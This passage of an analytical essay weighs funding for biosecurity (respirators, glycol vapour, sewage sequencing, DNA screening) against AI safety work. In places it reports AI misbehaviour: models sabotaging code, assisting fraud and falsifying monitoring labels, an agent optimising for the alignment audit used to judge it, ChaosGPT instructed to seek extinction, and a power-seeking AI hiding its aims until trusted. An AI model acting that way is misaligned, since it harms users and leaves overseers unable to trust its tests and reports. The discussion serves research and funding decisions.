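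Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, asked him about the argument that biosecurity is a waste of effort if AI "timelines" are short, meaning that very powerful AI is expected soon. According to this argument, an AI that shares human goals would devise better defences than people can, while an AI whose goal is to kill everyone would release many diseases at once, and a stockpile of masks would not protect people.

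Snyder-Beattie argues that even a friendly superintelligence would need time to manufacture things, so masks made beforehand might still be useful. He also points out that a hostile AI might not be all-powerful. One that had escaped from a laboratory and expected more capable rivals to appear soon might release a pathogen even if the chance of success was small. There could also be many AI systems with different goals, some of them destructive because a person chose those goals. Someone has already set up such a system, ChaosGPT, which was based on GPT-4 and instructed to cause human extinction, but it was not capable of doing so.

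Wiblin's argument also leaves out attacks that happen before transformative AI arrives. If AI arrives in three years, the quick project removes 0.2 percentage points of risk before then and 0.4 afterwards. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI takes over as soon as it arrives, and that the defences do nothing to prevent it. The project's expected benefit then falls from 0.6 to 0.5 points. If the chance of takeover is 90%, the benefit falls to 0.24 points, which is still two fifths of its original value. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for biosecurity much more when takeover is nearly certain.

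The projects most likely to help by the end of 2028 use equipment and methods that already exist. They include stockpiling respirators, telling people how to make their homes safer, and checking DNA orders more carefully. Sequencing wastewater could also help. However, in 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected the leading American project to detect a new pathogen only shortly before 1% of the population had caught it. He called that quite late, but still useful against a disease that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms.

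Even the quick projects could fall behind schedule. At the time of the interview, Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one of the respirators for a full working week, and he named the lack of testing as one of the plan's main weaknesses.

Other projects will almost certainly not be finished by 2028. Snyder-Beattie hopes that AI will eventually design new antibiotics and antivirals within days of an outbreak, but he doesn't think anyone could build such a system in two and a half years. Shulman's sealed buildings would take much longer, as would training someone who is only now starting a doctorate.

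These slower projects become much more valuable if AI arrives late. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says transformative AI is likely a decade away. If AI arrives in ten years, the example's quick project removes 1.25 percentage points of risk and the slow one removes 0.72. The quick project still removes more risk because the slow one finishes after three of the five dangerous years. A project that took five or six years could do better than either, so a ten-year forecast supports longer projects as well as emergency stockpiles.

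Readers with short timelines should also avoid discounting biological risk twice, because Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% estimate, as Cotra noted, already allows for superintelligence arriving soon.

### AI safety work with long lead times

Timelines affect slow AI safety projects in the same way. Founding a research institute, training new researchers or developing a theory of how AI systems form goals could take a decade. If transformative AI arrives in three years, most of that work will be too late. A friendly superintelligence could do the remaining research itself, so the argument that AI will solve biosecurity also applies to some AI safety work.

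*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that Forethought, its publisher, describes as rough, recommends considering how likely each possible arrival date for transformative AI is and how much a strategy would achieve if AI arrived then. The second factor can favour planning for later dates. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that the date is too uncertain to plan around a single forecast. Recruiting people and doing foundational research often achieve more if AI arrives late, which can make up for the chance that they do not pay off in time.

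A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI is late, and work aimed at late AI to be less useful if AI is early. In the invented example, too, the quick project helps on either date and the slow one helps only on the later date. But the slow project removes more risk if AI takes 20 years, so not everyone should necessarily do quick work just because it helps on either date.

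Timelines therefore matter more for choosing projects within each field than for choosing between the fields, though they have some effect on the second choice. If AI risk is 25% regardless of when AI arrives, the example's ratio of AI risk to biological risk is about 7 if AI arrives in 20 years and 12.5 if it arrives in three. Early arrival probably also raises AI risk by leaving less time for safety research, which would increase the ratio further.

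## What biosecurity money can buy

Most of the quick projects in biosecurity belong to the "four pillars" plan that Snyder-Beattie published in October 2025. The pillars are respirators, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three are meant to keep essential workers alive, so that they can keep supplying power, water and food until the medical countermeasures are ready. Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three pillars could be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

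| Pillar | Goal | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Most of the world's critical workers can get a good respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the US |
| Protected buildings | Randomly chosen people can retrofit a building within two weeks, cutting exposure to pathogens outside 1,000- to 100,000-fold | $5–10 million a year |
| Early detection | People widely recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world | Under about $100 million a year |
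| Medical countermeasures | Scientists can produce a treatment or vaccine once they have identified the threat | None given |

Over the two and a quarter years between publication and the deadline, these costs add up to about $750 million, which fits within the $1 billion total. But the respirator budget covers only the United States, and the goal is global. Wiblin guessed that there might be a billion essential workers worldwide. Respirators for all of them would cost $10 billion even at $10 each.

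If the plan halved a 2% risk for $1 billion, as Snyder-Beattie's team hopes, each $10 million would reduce the risk by an average of 0.01 percentage points. The halving is a judgement, though, and the $1 billion doesn't include the fourth pillar.

No single defence has to stop every threat. RAND analysed physical defences against three kinds of airborne pathogen. It considered respirators and air cleaning for one that spreads fast, early detection for one that spreads widely before causing symptoms, and safe zones with protective equipment for one that persists in the environment.

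### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Attackers have a large cost advantage. Snyder-Beattie gave 80,000 Hours the example of smallpox. After September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion, and a researcher later made a related virus for about $100,000. The vaccine cost about 10,000 times as much as the virus, or 1,000 times as much if a real attacker would spend ten times what the researcher did.

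Snyder-Beattie separately asks whether a defender who is willing to pay can protect most people. For a long time almost nothing could stop a nuclear missile, but a microbe cannot get through a wall or a good filter, and it is small enough for heat, ultraviolet light or simple chemicals to destroy. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes, with an attacker who infects the first. The defender may be unable to save that person but can block the way to the others.

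Defending with respirators still costs 300 to 5,000 times as much as attacking, since a stockpile costs $300–500 million and an attack costs $100,000 to $1 million. But a respirator protects against any pathogen people breathe in, whereas a vaccine usually protects against one disease. The defender can therefore pay once every decade or so instead of once for every new pathogen, which a rich country can afford.

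### Respirators

Snyder-Beattie starts with protecting the lungs because they have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes and nobody can stop breathing for long. He favours elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. They typically have a protection factor of at least 100, so they block at least 99% of particles. He gives disposable N95 masks a factor of 10 to 100 and surgical masks less than 10. Powered respirators reach about 10,000 but cost $600 to $2,500.

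If an infected person's mask lets out 1% of particles and another person's mask lets in 1% of those, only 0.01% get through, so two masks with a protection factor of 100 give a combined factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles. It works only if both people wear masks that fit and that also filter the air they breathe out, which many older models do not. Beards break the seal, but he says the model he uses fits 90% of faces without training.

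The time people spend without masks matters more than the quality of the filter. Suppose people have their masks off for 10% of their contact with each other, and that infections fall in proportion to exposure. Even perfect masks would then leave a tenth of the infections. If a disease normally passes from each person to 15 others, roughly as measles does, each case would still cause 1.5 more and the outbreak would grow. With masks off for only 5% of contact, each case would cause about 0.75 more and the outbreak would shrink.

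Many people wore masks badly or not at all during COVID-19, but Snyder-Beattie argues that they would try much harder if infection meant almost certain death. He admits that health workers dislike elastomeric respirators, which look frightening, muffle speech and collect condensation. Speakers at a workshop on bird flu, recorded in the National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026), said that heat makes tight masks hard to wear in a milking parlour and that workers are unlikely to wear equipment if they do not understand why they need it.

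Those farm workers faced much less danger than Snyder-Beattie has in mind, so their reluctance doesn't refute him. His reply is weakest for a disease that kills after a long delay, because people would see few deaths during the months when masks could help most and would have to trust a warning from scientists.

Snyder-Beattie's budget of under $500 million for 30 million respirators allows less than $17 for each. He says current models cost less than $50. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a typical price of $20–40, at which 30 million would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion. His budget therefore depends on a price that manufacturers have not yet reached with a suitable mask. He is reasonably confident of getting to $10 by using food-grade silicone, fitting one filter instead of two and manufacturing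 in bulk. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make elastomeric respirators for less than $5. The first three pillars together stay under $1 billion as long as a respirator costs less than about $25.

The number of people who would need protective equipment is at least as uncertain as its price. Snyder-Beattie cites studies suggesting that protecting 12 to 45 million Americans would keep infrastructure running. RAND's *Personal Protective Equipment Prioritization and Demand* (2026) estimates that between 5.3 million and 85.7 million workers would need protective equipment, depending on which industries count as vital, who can work from home and how much exposure is acceptable. At $17 each, equipping them would cost between about $90 million and nearly $1.5 billion.

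Estimates of shelf life also vary. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a respirator lasts 20 years in storage, so a $10 respirator would cost 50 cents a year. The Federation of American Scientists says the facepiece often lasts ten years and the filters five, and puts the cost to employers at around $3 per worker per year. Snyder-Beattie also said that covering every American would be two orders of magnitude cheaper than missile defence, which costs about $10 billion a year. If respirators cost $10 each and lasted 20 years, supplying 340 million people would cost $170 million a year, about 60 times less. That is still small for a national defence programme, but replacing filters would add to it.

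The case for reusable respirators over disposable ones is strong even for an ordinary pandemic. In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, which would last 50 million essential workers less than 11 days if each used one a day. An American manufacturers' association claims in Textile World's *New York Hands Out Chinese Masks During Wildfire Smoke Emergency* (2026) that its members could produce up to 1.5 billion a year in an emergency. At that rate of use, the same workers would go through a year's production in 30 days.

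Supplying the same workers with N95s for six months would take nine billion masks and cost $4.5 billion to $9 billion. Fifty million reusable respirators would cost $1 billion to $2 billion at current prices, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that they need only 1.5% as much warehouse space. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) also considers stockpiling enough disposable masks prohibitively expensive, and expects the shortages of 2020 to recur if the country relies on buying them during a crisis.

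Government purchases fall far short of these ambitions. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended that the US government start with 200,000 respirators for about $10 million, which is less than 1% of Snyder-Beattie's target. In 2025 he knew of only one large order, from the Department of Defense. Many American states had begun to get rid of equipment they bought in 2020 as it expired. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two- to three-year campaign to persuade one government to keep a well-funded stockpile and regularly replace the masks before they expire.

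AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (2026) reports that the manufacturer of the ElastoMaskPro, one of the newer masks, voluntarily gave up a US approval in March. Nobody may now sell or use masks with that approval number. AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, did not say why the manufacturer gave it up. The mask appears to be the one Snyder-Beattie showed on the podcast, so a large buyer would need to find out.

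Respirators might not reach workers within 24 hours, even from a fully stocked warehouse, so the Federation of American Scientists wants employers to keep a respirator at work for each critical employee. Employers who provide respirators must normally run a full protection programme that includes medical evaluations, so the Federation also asks regulators to say in advance when they would relax the rules.

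Snyder-Beattie suggests that donors could buy the respirators themselves if governments are slow to act. Buying 30 million at $10 each would cost $300 million. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a little over $260 million in biosecurity grants since the programme began in 2015, so even the cheap version would probably need several large donors.

### Protected buildings

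People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. If a disease spreads only between people, most can do so safely at home, and Snyder-Beattie thinks masks would be enough for a time. Protected buildings become essential if the pathogen persists outdoors, as mirror bacteria might.

One cheap method uses glycol vapour, which theatres use to make stage fog. It seems to kill microbes by damaging their membranes and drying them out, and it works at concentrations too low to see. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found reductions in airborne pathogens of about 10,000-fold. That is close to a best case, because in a real building fresh air carries the vapour away. Snyder-Beattie expects about a 30-fold reduction in practice, well short of the plan's 1,000-fold minimum. A second, independent measure with the same effect would bring the total reduction to about 900-fold.

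According to Snyder-Beattie, the United States already produces enough triethylene glycol, mostly for processing natural gas, to treat all its industrial floor space and some of its homes continuously. On the podcast he demonstrated propylene glycol, a related chemical. He considers the vapours extremely safe but wants more research on long-term exposure. Nobody has worked out how to redirect the supply in an emergency.

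Filtration could protect people better if the outside air were heavily contaminated. A fan blows air into the building through a fine filter, and the slightly higher pressure inside pushes air out through the cracks so wind cannot carry pathogens in. Hospital clean rooms work this way, as do laboratories that keep mice alive without immune systems.

The difficulty is sheltering millions of people. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their whole populations, but together they have only about 0.2% of the world's people. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* proposes a cheaper shelter, though its author admits to limited knowledge of microbiology. Even at $10,000 each, shelters for all of America's roughly 130 million households would cost $1.3 trillion.

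Snyder-Beattie hopes people could improvise air filtration at home. About 60% of American houses have a furnace fan powerful enough to push air through a fine filter, and he thinks people could make the filters from fibreglass insulation. In houses without such a fan, a vacuum cleaner or leaf blower might work. By 2027 he wants a tested guidebook, or an AI assistant that can use photographs of a house to explain how to seal it.

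The goal of having frightened, untrained people do this in two weeks may be the least plausible in the plan. When he gave the interview, the method worked only in theory and nobody was studying it full time. But finding out whether it works in practice would cost $5–10 million a year, a small part of the budget, and if it clearly failed, donors would know to look for other protection against environmental pathogens.

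The plan also offers much less certain protection against mirror bacteria than against a contagious virus, because respirators would be less effective. The factor of 10,000 requires masks on both the source and the person exposed, but mirror bacteria could come from soil or diseased trees. A worker outdoors would have only the factor of 100 from their own mask. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that this would be enough, but nobody knows how many bacteria would be in the air. Some elastomeric respirators regularly exceed 300 or even 1,000, and some military gas masks exceed 10,000, at a higher price. Workers could also wear improvised hoods supplied with filtered air.

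A slower option is far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200–230 nanometres. SecureBio's *Physical Defenses* says lamps on walls and ceilings can quickly inactivate microbes in the air and on surfaces without significant health risks to people in the room. SecureBio helped develop the technology and led work on a safety review in 2022, so it is not a neutral source. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies and does not think the lamps could be everywhere within two years.

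Lamps and built-in filters are attractive mainly because they need no one's cooperation once running. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues that people can't be relied on to wear masks properly, whereas widespread far-UVC could in theory end an outbreak before anyone noticed it. Cleaner air would also prevent ordinary colds and flu, which gives building owners a reason to pay for it before an emergency.

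Work on protecting buildings from airborne pathogens had grown by mid-2026. According to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from groups working on catastrophic biological risk, Coefficient Giving had recommended several grants for research in this area. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, was presenting its work on glycol vapours and far-UVC at scientific conferences. Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections, was hiring its first science and strategy staff. These are signs of money and interest, but they do not yet show that ordinary buildings can meet the plan's standard.

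### Early detection

Respirators help only if people know they need to wear them. Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms that standard tests cannot explain. This can work quickly. Scientists in Wuhan, for example, sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases. But it fails for a disease that spreads for years without symptoms, or one that looks like flu. In Seattle in early 2020, doctors sent patients home without testing them because it was flu season.

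Metagenomic sequencing can detect a pathogen before people show symptoms. Researchers take samples from sewage or from apparently healthy people, sequence all the genetic material, and look for anything unfamiliar or becoming more common. Snyder-Beattie wants such a system to detect a pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1% of people. If infections double every three days, they would reach about 50% of people after nine doublings, or 27 days, and everyone after ten. The claim that detection at 0.1% leaves about a month is therefore right under what he calls a very simplistic model.

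The month also has to cover collecting samples, sequencing them, confirming the result and persuading governments to act. If those steps took two weeks, 13 days would remain. Detection at 1% gives only 17 days before half of people have caught the disease, so the same steps would leave three days. The weakest assumption is that officials would act on a strange sequence before many people were visibly ill.

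Finding a pathogen earlier is also expensive. Wiblin pointed out that catching it at 0.1% instead of 1% takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this is a big problem. If infections double every three days, the earlier detection gives ten more days of warning. The gain is much larger for a slow disease. If infections doubled every 30 days, detection at 0.1% would leave about nine months to respond, and detection at 1% would leave more than five. Even a modest system could therefore be very valuable against the silent pathogens it is designed for. Snyder-Beattie expects traditional methods to remain better for containing a fast outbreak.

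Snyder-Beattie expected the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Coefficient Giving funds, to reach the 1% level by the end of 2025. That year, its team of about ten was analysing wastewater from more than 20 sewage systems across the United States and testing nasal swabs from people on the Boston subway. It has already found that influenza C was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city, which ordinary testing had missed because doctors seldom test for influenza C.

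Pathogen monitoring coverage is still thin for the goal of protecting the world. Aircraft wastewater could help, because it comes from many places and the cold and detergent preserve the samples. The current method also filters out most bacteria to make viruses easier to find, so it could miss a bacterial threat that resembles a common species. Snyder-Beattie expects dying forests and animals to make mirror bacteria obvious, so detecting them would hardly require this monitoring.

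An attacker with good AI tools might design a virus whose sequence looks unlike that of any known virus. Snyder-Beattie argues that defenders could use the same tools and that checking a sequence should be easier than creating it. This is plausible, but he argues by analogy with computer science, and defenders would still have to build software that looks for unfamiliar designs. Blueprint Biosecurity asked for proposals, due 21 August 2026, on computational detection, sample processing and modelling, so basic parts of the method were still under development.

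### Vaccines and drugs

Masks and sealed rooms can't end a catastrophe, so the plan eventually needs a medical solution. Snyder-Beattie's "wrench hypothesis" is that one should exist because anything that copies itself has to take in materials and run delicate molecular machinery. A suitable molecule could jam that machinery, as antibiotics do in bacteria, without jamming ours. The defender also acts after the attacker and can target several weak points at once. Someone could use similar methods to design poisons for people, but poisons do not reproduce and spread.

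The hypothesis concerns what is possible in the long run and does not guarantee that anyone could find the right molecule in time. Researchers have largely failed to develop an HIV vaccine in 40 years of work because the virus attacks the immune cells a vaccine relies on. Australian scientists once altered mousepox for an unrelated experiment and found that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mirror bacteria would need a different kind of vaccine from the mRNA ones that worked against COVID-19.

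Drugs are hard to prepare in advance. *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* points out that most medical countermeasures are specific to known pathogens, and that deliberate engineering can overcome many of the rest. Snyder-Beattie hopes an AI system will design drugs during an outbreak, but it would also have to reject those that are toxic or hard to manufacture. In 2025 he had one researcher studying the obstacles.

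*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* raises the counterargument that no law of physics prevents people from producing a vaccine or antiviral within a day. If that became possible, most other defences would matter much less. But testing and manufacturing are the slow steps today, and a donor who wants protection by 2028 can't count on skipping them. Private investors have taken some interest. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* reports that Red Queen Bio raised $15 million to design treatments against bioterrorism, but argues that the business case for biosecurity depends on another pandemic.

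Donors can buy respirators now and count them, but the effect of funding the fourth pillar, drug research, is less certain. That research already attracts many scientists for commercial and medical reasons, and Snyder-Beattie was still looking for someone to work out whether extra philanthropic money would speed it up.

### DNA synthesis screening

All four pillars are meant for when prevention has failed. Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A", and it received most of his programme's budget in 2025. One of the main parts of prevention is DNA synthesis screening. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from companies, and by screening these orders the companies can stop some attackers before they have the materials for a weapon.

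To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for it. If something looks wrong, a specialist examines the order, asks the customer to explain it and can refuse to fill it. The company may also report the customer to the police. Records of past orders help investigators and may deter people who fear being traced. Some companies do not screen, and existing checks can miss dangerous orders.

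The United States has relied on federal funding to promote screening. A White House framework from April 2024 required researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not cover other sales. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework. As of July 2026, supporters of screening were still asking Congress for a general legal requirement. The British government published guidance in October 2024 that asked companies to screen but did not require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies to screen, but the Act will have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

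A general duty to screen matters because voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. They pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers to competitors that don't screen. This may be why some DNA manufacturers want regulation. According to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, manufacturers joined national security experts and the heads of major AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. One of the organisers called the effort "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". The lack of a law is hard to reconcile with that description, although Congress can be slow to act even when people agree in principle.

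Money can still improve screening while legislators decide. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, has supported an externally auditable standard for checking customers, and software that tries to predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with known ones. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* reports that Aclid, a start-up that builds screening systems, raised $4 million. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a respirator stockpile. Screening may therefore be the better choice for a small donor who worries mainly about terrorists with few resources, but it offers little protection against a state that can make its own DNA.

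## Whether concrete interventions are a reason to prefer biosecurity

A donor can count respirators in a warehouse and test one on a face. Much AI safety work offers nothing comparable, and some people take this as a reason to put the next dollar into biosecurity even if AI is the larger risk. Ajeya Cotra's remark about murky theories of change in AI is a short version of the argument. In full, it has four steps:

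1. Biosecurity projects have a known mechanism, a price and a test of success.
2. Much AI safety work has none of these, and some of it may do harm, for example by speeding up AI.
3. An extra dollar therefore removes a larger share of biological risk than of AI risk.
4. The difference is large enough to make up for AI being the larger risk.

Tractability depends partly on whether a project has a known mechanism, which is a reason to expect it to work, and whether it could do harm, which lowers its expected effect. Prices and tests mostly help with measurement. We can know what a respirator costs and how well it filters without knowing whether a stockpile would cut the risk of extinction by a fifth or hardly at all. A project that is certain to remove 1% of a risk is also worth no more, on average, than one with a one-in-ten chance of removing 10%.

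Measurement does help indirectly, because funders can stop projects that are failing. Suppose ten projects would cost $1 million each, two of them will work, and a test after the first $100,000 shows which two. Funding all ten up to the test and then finishing only the two that work costs $2.8 million instead of $10 million, so the same budget produces about 3.6 times as many successful projects. This works only if the test measures something closely connected to the risk.

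If biological risk is 2% and the four pillars plan halves it for $1 billion, as Snyder-Beattie's team hopes, the plan would remove one percentage point of risk. If AI risk is 25%, an extra $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to remove 4% of that risk to match it. If the plan removed only a tenth of biological risk, the AI safety spending would have to remove only 0.8% of AI risk.

### What AI safety money buys in 2026

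Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks the second step is out of date. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he says the field used to consist mostly of theorising and persuading people to care, but now has plenty of well-defined projects. He lists 39, including training deceptive models in order to learn how to detect deception, and building classifiers that block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Karnofsky is not neutral, because his wife co-founded Anthropic and he has a large financial stake in it. But some of the work he describes has since produced results that others can check.

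*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is one example. The study used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and try it for about 30 minutes on one processor. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, a full run cost at most $960, not including the processors.

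Chen and colleagues scored the agents by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result their method closed. A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would close half the gap. They took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

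The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and appeared in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The agents also did better than 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the behaviours between them, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them. If this holds more widely, extra human researchers would add least to the parts of AI safety where results are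 easiest to measure.

In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% probably overstates how aligned the trained model was.

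So this work has a mechanism, a price and a test, but the results don't show how much existential risk it removes. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents that worked on a single benchmark got results that did not generalise, which shows that a model can score well without improving more broadly. The agents also need a benchmark to work on, and the most dangerous failures may be new ones that have none. Anthropic's blog calls the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title omits "reliably" and refers only to "well-characterized" failures, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

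Other money goes toward finding problems. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. The same month, it described a way to confine knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to parts of a model that developers can switch off. If this method works in leading models, it could also reduce biological risk.

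AI safety work has also produced company policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, and anyone can check whether a company has one. But according to *Have we already lost?*, many of these policies never mention ending a model's deployment, and Anthropic, which pioneered them, has since made its own substantially less strict. A donor who measured success by counting published policies would have been too optimistic.

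### Tests that stand in for the real event

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute think the gap between test results and safety is a general problem for the field. They point out that nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal states. Researchers must then judge what the results imply about the real case, and people may be systematically bad at this.

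Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they all miss the same models, they will still fail together 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse when AI agents do the research, because agents with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. If agents are also trained to win human approval, the errors left in their work will be the ones people are least likely to notice.

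Karnofsky described an even harder case to 80,000 Hours, in which a power-seeking AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong until people have put it in charge of nearly everything. Until then, no test of its behaviour would find a problem.

Biosecurity has a similar problem, because nobody can release a deadly pathogen to test the defences. *The four pillars* gives each of its first three pillars a "tentative victory condition", but these are conditions for being prepared, and meeting them would not show that people would use the equipment properly.

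Even so, I would trust the biological tests more.

Biosecurity interventions can be easier to test in advance than AI safety measures. A filter stops particles of a given size whether or not they are dangerous, so researchers can test it with harmless ones. An AI might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which a pathogen cannot do. A government could also rehearse getting respirators to workers within 24 hours. This advantage is greatest for respirators and much smaller for improvised clean rooms.

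### When safety work backfires

*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* gives a specific version of the claim that AI safety work may speed up AI. In the post, a problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI until it is solved. Solving such a problem brings the release forward, leaving less time for problems that leaders don't notice. Work on jailbreaks or sycophancy could therefore have little value or even do harm, while making a hidden danger obvious is almost as good as removing it. By this reasoning, the July case studies would be worth more than the August fixes.

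The post also gives alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that solving the visible problems of current models may be a necessary step towards solving the hidden ones. The post's argument assumes that leaders would wait. If competition would make them release the system anyway, fixing its visible faults loses little time.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes almost the opposite danger. Without regulation, safety measures are optional, so cautious companies adopt them and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. This danger depends on safety measures being burdensome. Karnofsky thinks companies can often get large safety benefits with very little burden, and a fix that needs 2,400 training examples would hardly slow a company down. The first objection applies more to fixes that are easy to adopt and the second to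 burdensome ones, so it would be a mistake to count both at full strength against the same project.

Past AI safety work also gives grounds for concern. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other possible harms it lists include bad regulation, activism that turns people against the cause, and weak research that creates a false sense of security. It still puts the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at about 60%, but does not claim that this is a carefully considered view.

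If the possible good and harm are equally large, a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing harm leave a fifth of the expected benefit. With AI risk at 12.5 times biological risk, and everything else equal, a dollar for AI safety would then do 2.5 times as much good as a dollar for biosecurity. At 51%, only a fiftieth of the benefit remains, and a dollar for biosecurity would do four times as much. The post quotes Karnofsky as saying he thinks the odds are usually even worse than 51 to 49, though he is still excited to work in the field. His point was that people generally overestimate how reliably their actions do good, so biosecurity needs some discount too. The discount should be small for stockpiling respirators because that is unlikely to cause a pandemic.

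### Many pathogens, few ways in

The case for respirators is that pathogens have only a few ways into the human body, and the body hardly changes. A hostile AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy, politics or persuasion, as well as through a pathogen. Blocking one of these routes leaves the others open, although Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that good defences could make biological weapons less appealing to an AI.

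Biosecurity can also build on older institutions. Countries know where to report outbreaks, laboratories have containment standards, and a treaty bans biological weapons. The rules for AI are newer and less settled, and experts disagree more about what those rules should prevent. Someone who joins biosecurity can therefore improve existing systems. But those systems also account for much of the money already going into biology, which makes the field less neglected and partly offsets the gain in tractability.

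AI risk looks easier to control at its source than engineered pandemics do. Thousands of people may eventually be able to make a dangerous pathogen, while only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems. If researchers found a reliable way to give those systems good goals, and every company used it, this would block every route to AI takeover at once. No single biosecurity measure could stop everyone who might make a pathogen. However, capable open-weight models make AI risk harder to control at its source.

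AI could do harm in many different ways, which is a strong reason to think that defending against a hostile AI is less tractable than defending against a pathogen, but a much weaker reason to think that preventing a hostile AI is less tractable than preventing a biological attack. However, AI researchers have the most trouble telling whether their work has succeeded when they work on prevention.

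### Long shots at a larger risk

Funders like results they can count, so measurable work can attract more money than it deserves. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* adds that researchers and funders often overlook the same problems that leaders overlook. This is a good objection to some AI safety spending, such as on fixing jailbreaks, because companies have commercial reasons to do that work and AI agents can now do part of it cheaply. But it is a poor objection to funding respirators, which have attracted few large orders despite being easy to measure.

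A small chance of reducing a much larger risk can also be worth more than a reliable reduction in a smaller one. Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that most of the biosecurity projects on their list could each cut catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1%, though they had not investigated the details thoroughly. If that risk is 2%, a 1% cut lowers it by 0.02 percentage points. An AI safety project that cost the same would match this in expectation if it had a 1.6% chance of removing 5% of a 25% risk.

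Long shots can therefore be good bets, but it is very hard to tell a 1.6% chance of success from a 0.16% chance, and at 0.16% the biosecurity project would be ten times better. The 1% figure for biosecurity is also a guess, but errors in it are easier to find because people can test many parts of the project. Concreteness is a good reason to prefer a respirator stockpile to an AI project whose supporters can't say what would count as failure. It is a weaker reason to prefer biosecurity to AI safety as a whole, since some AI projects now have clear tests and some biosecurity projects, such as drug design during an outbreak, do not.

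The argument may also apply better to people than to money. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports that biosecurity specialists have a clear plan and available funding, but too few people who can run a large project independently. It favors sending the next three to five such people who are undecided into biology instead of AI, even if they have no background in the subject. A national respirator stockpile still needs more money, but extra money for the smaller projects may achieve little until someone is available to spend it well.

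## What COVID-19 changed

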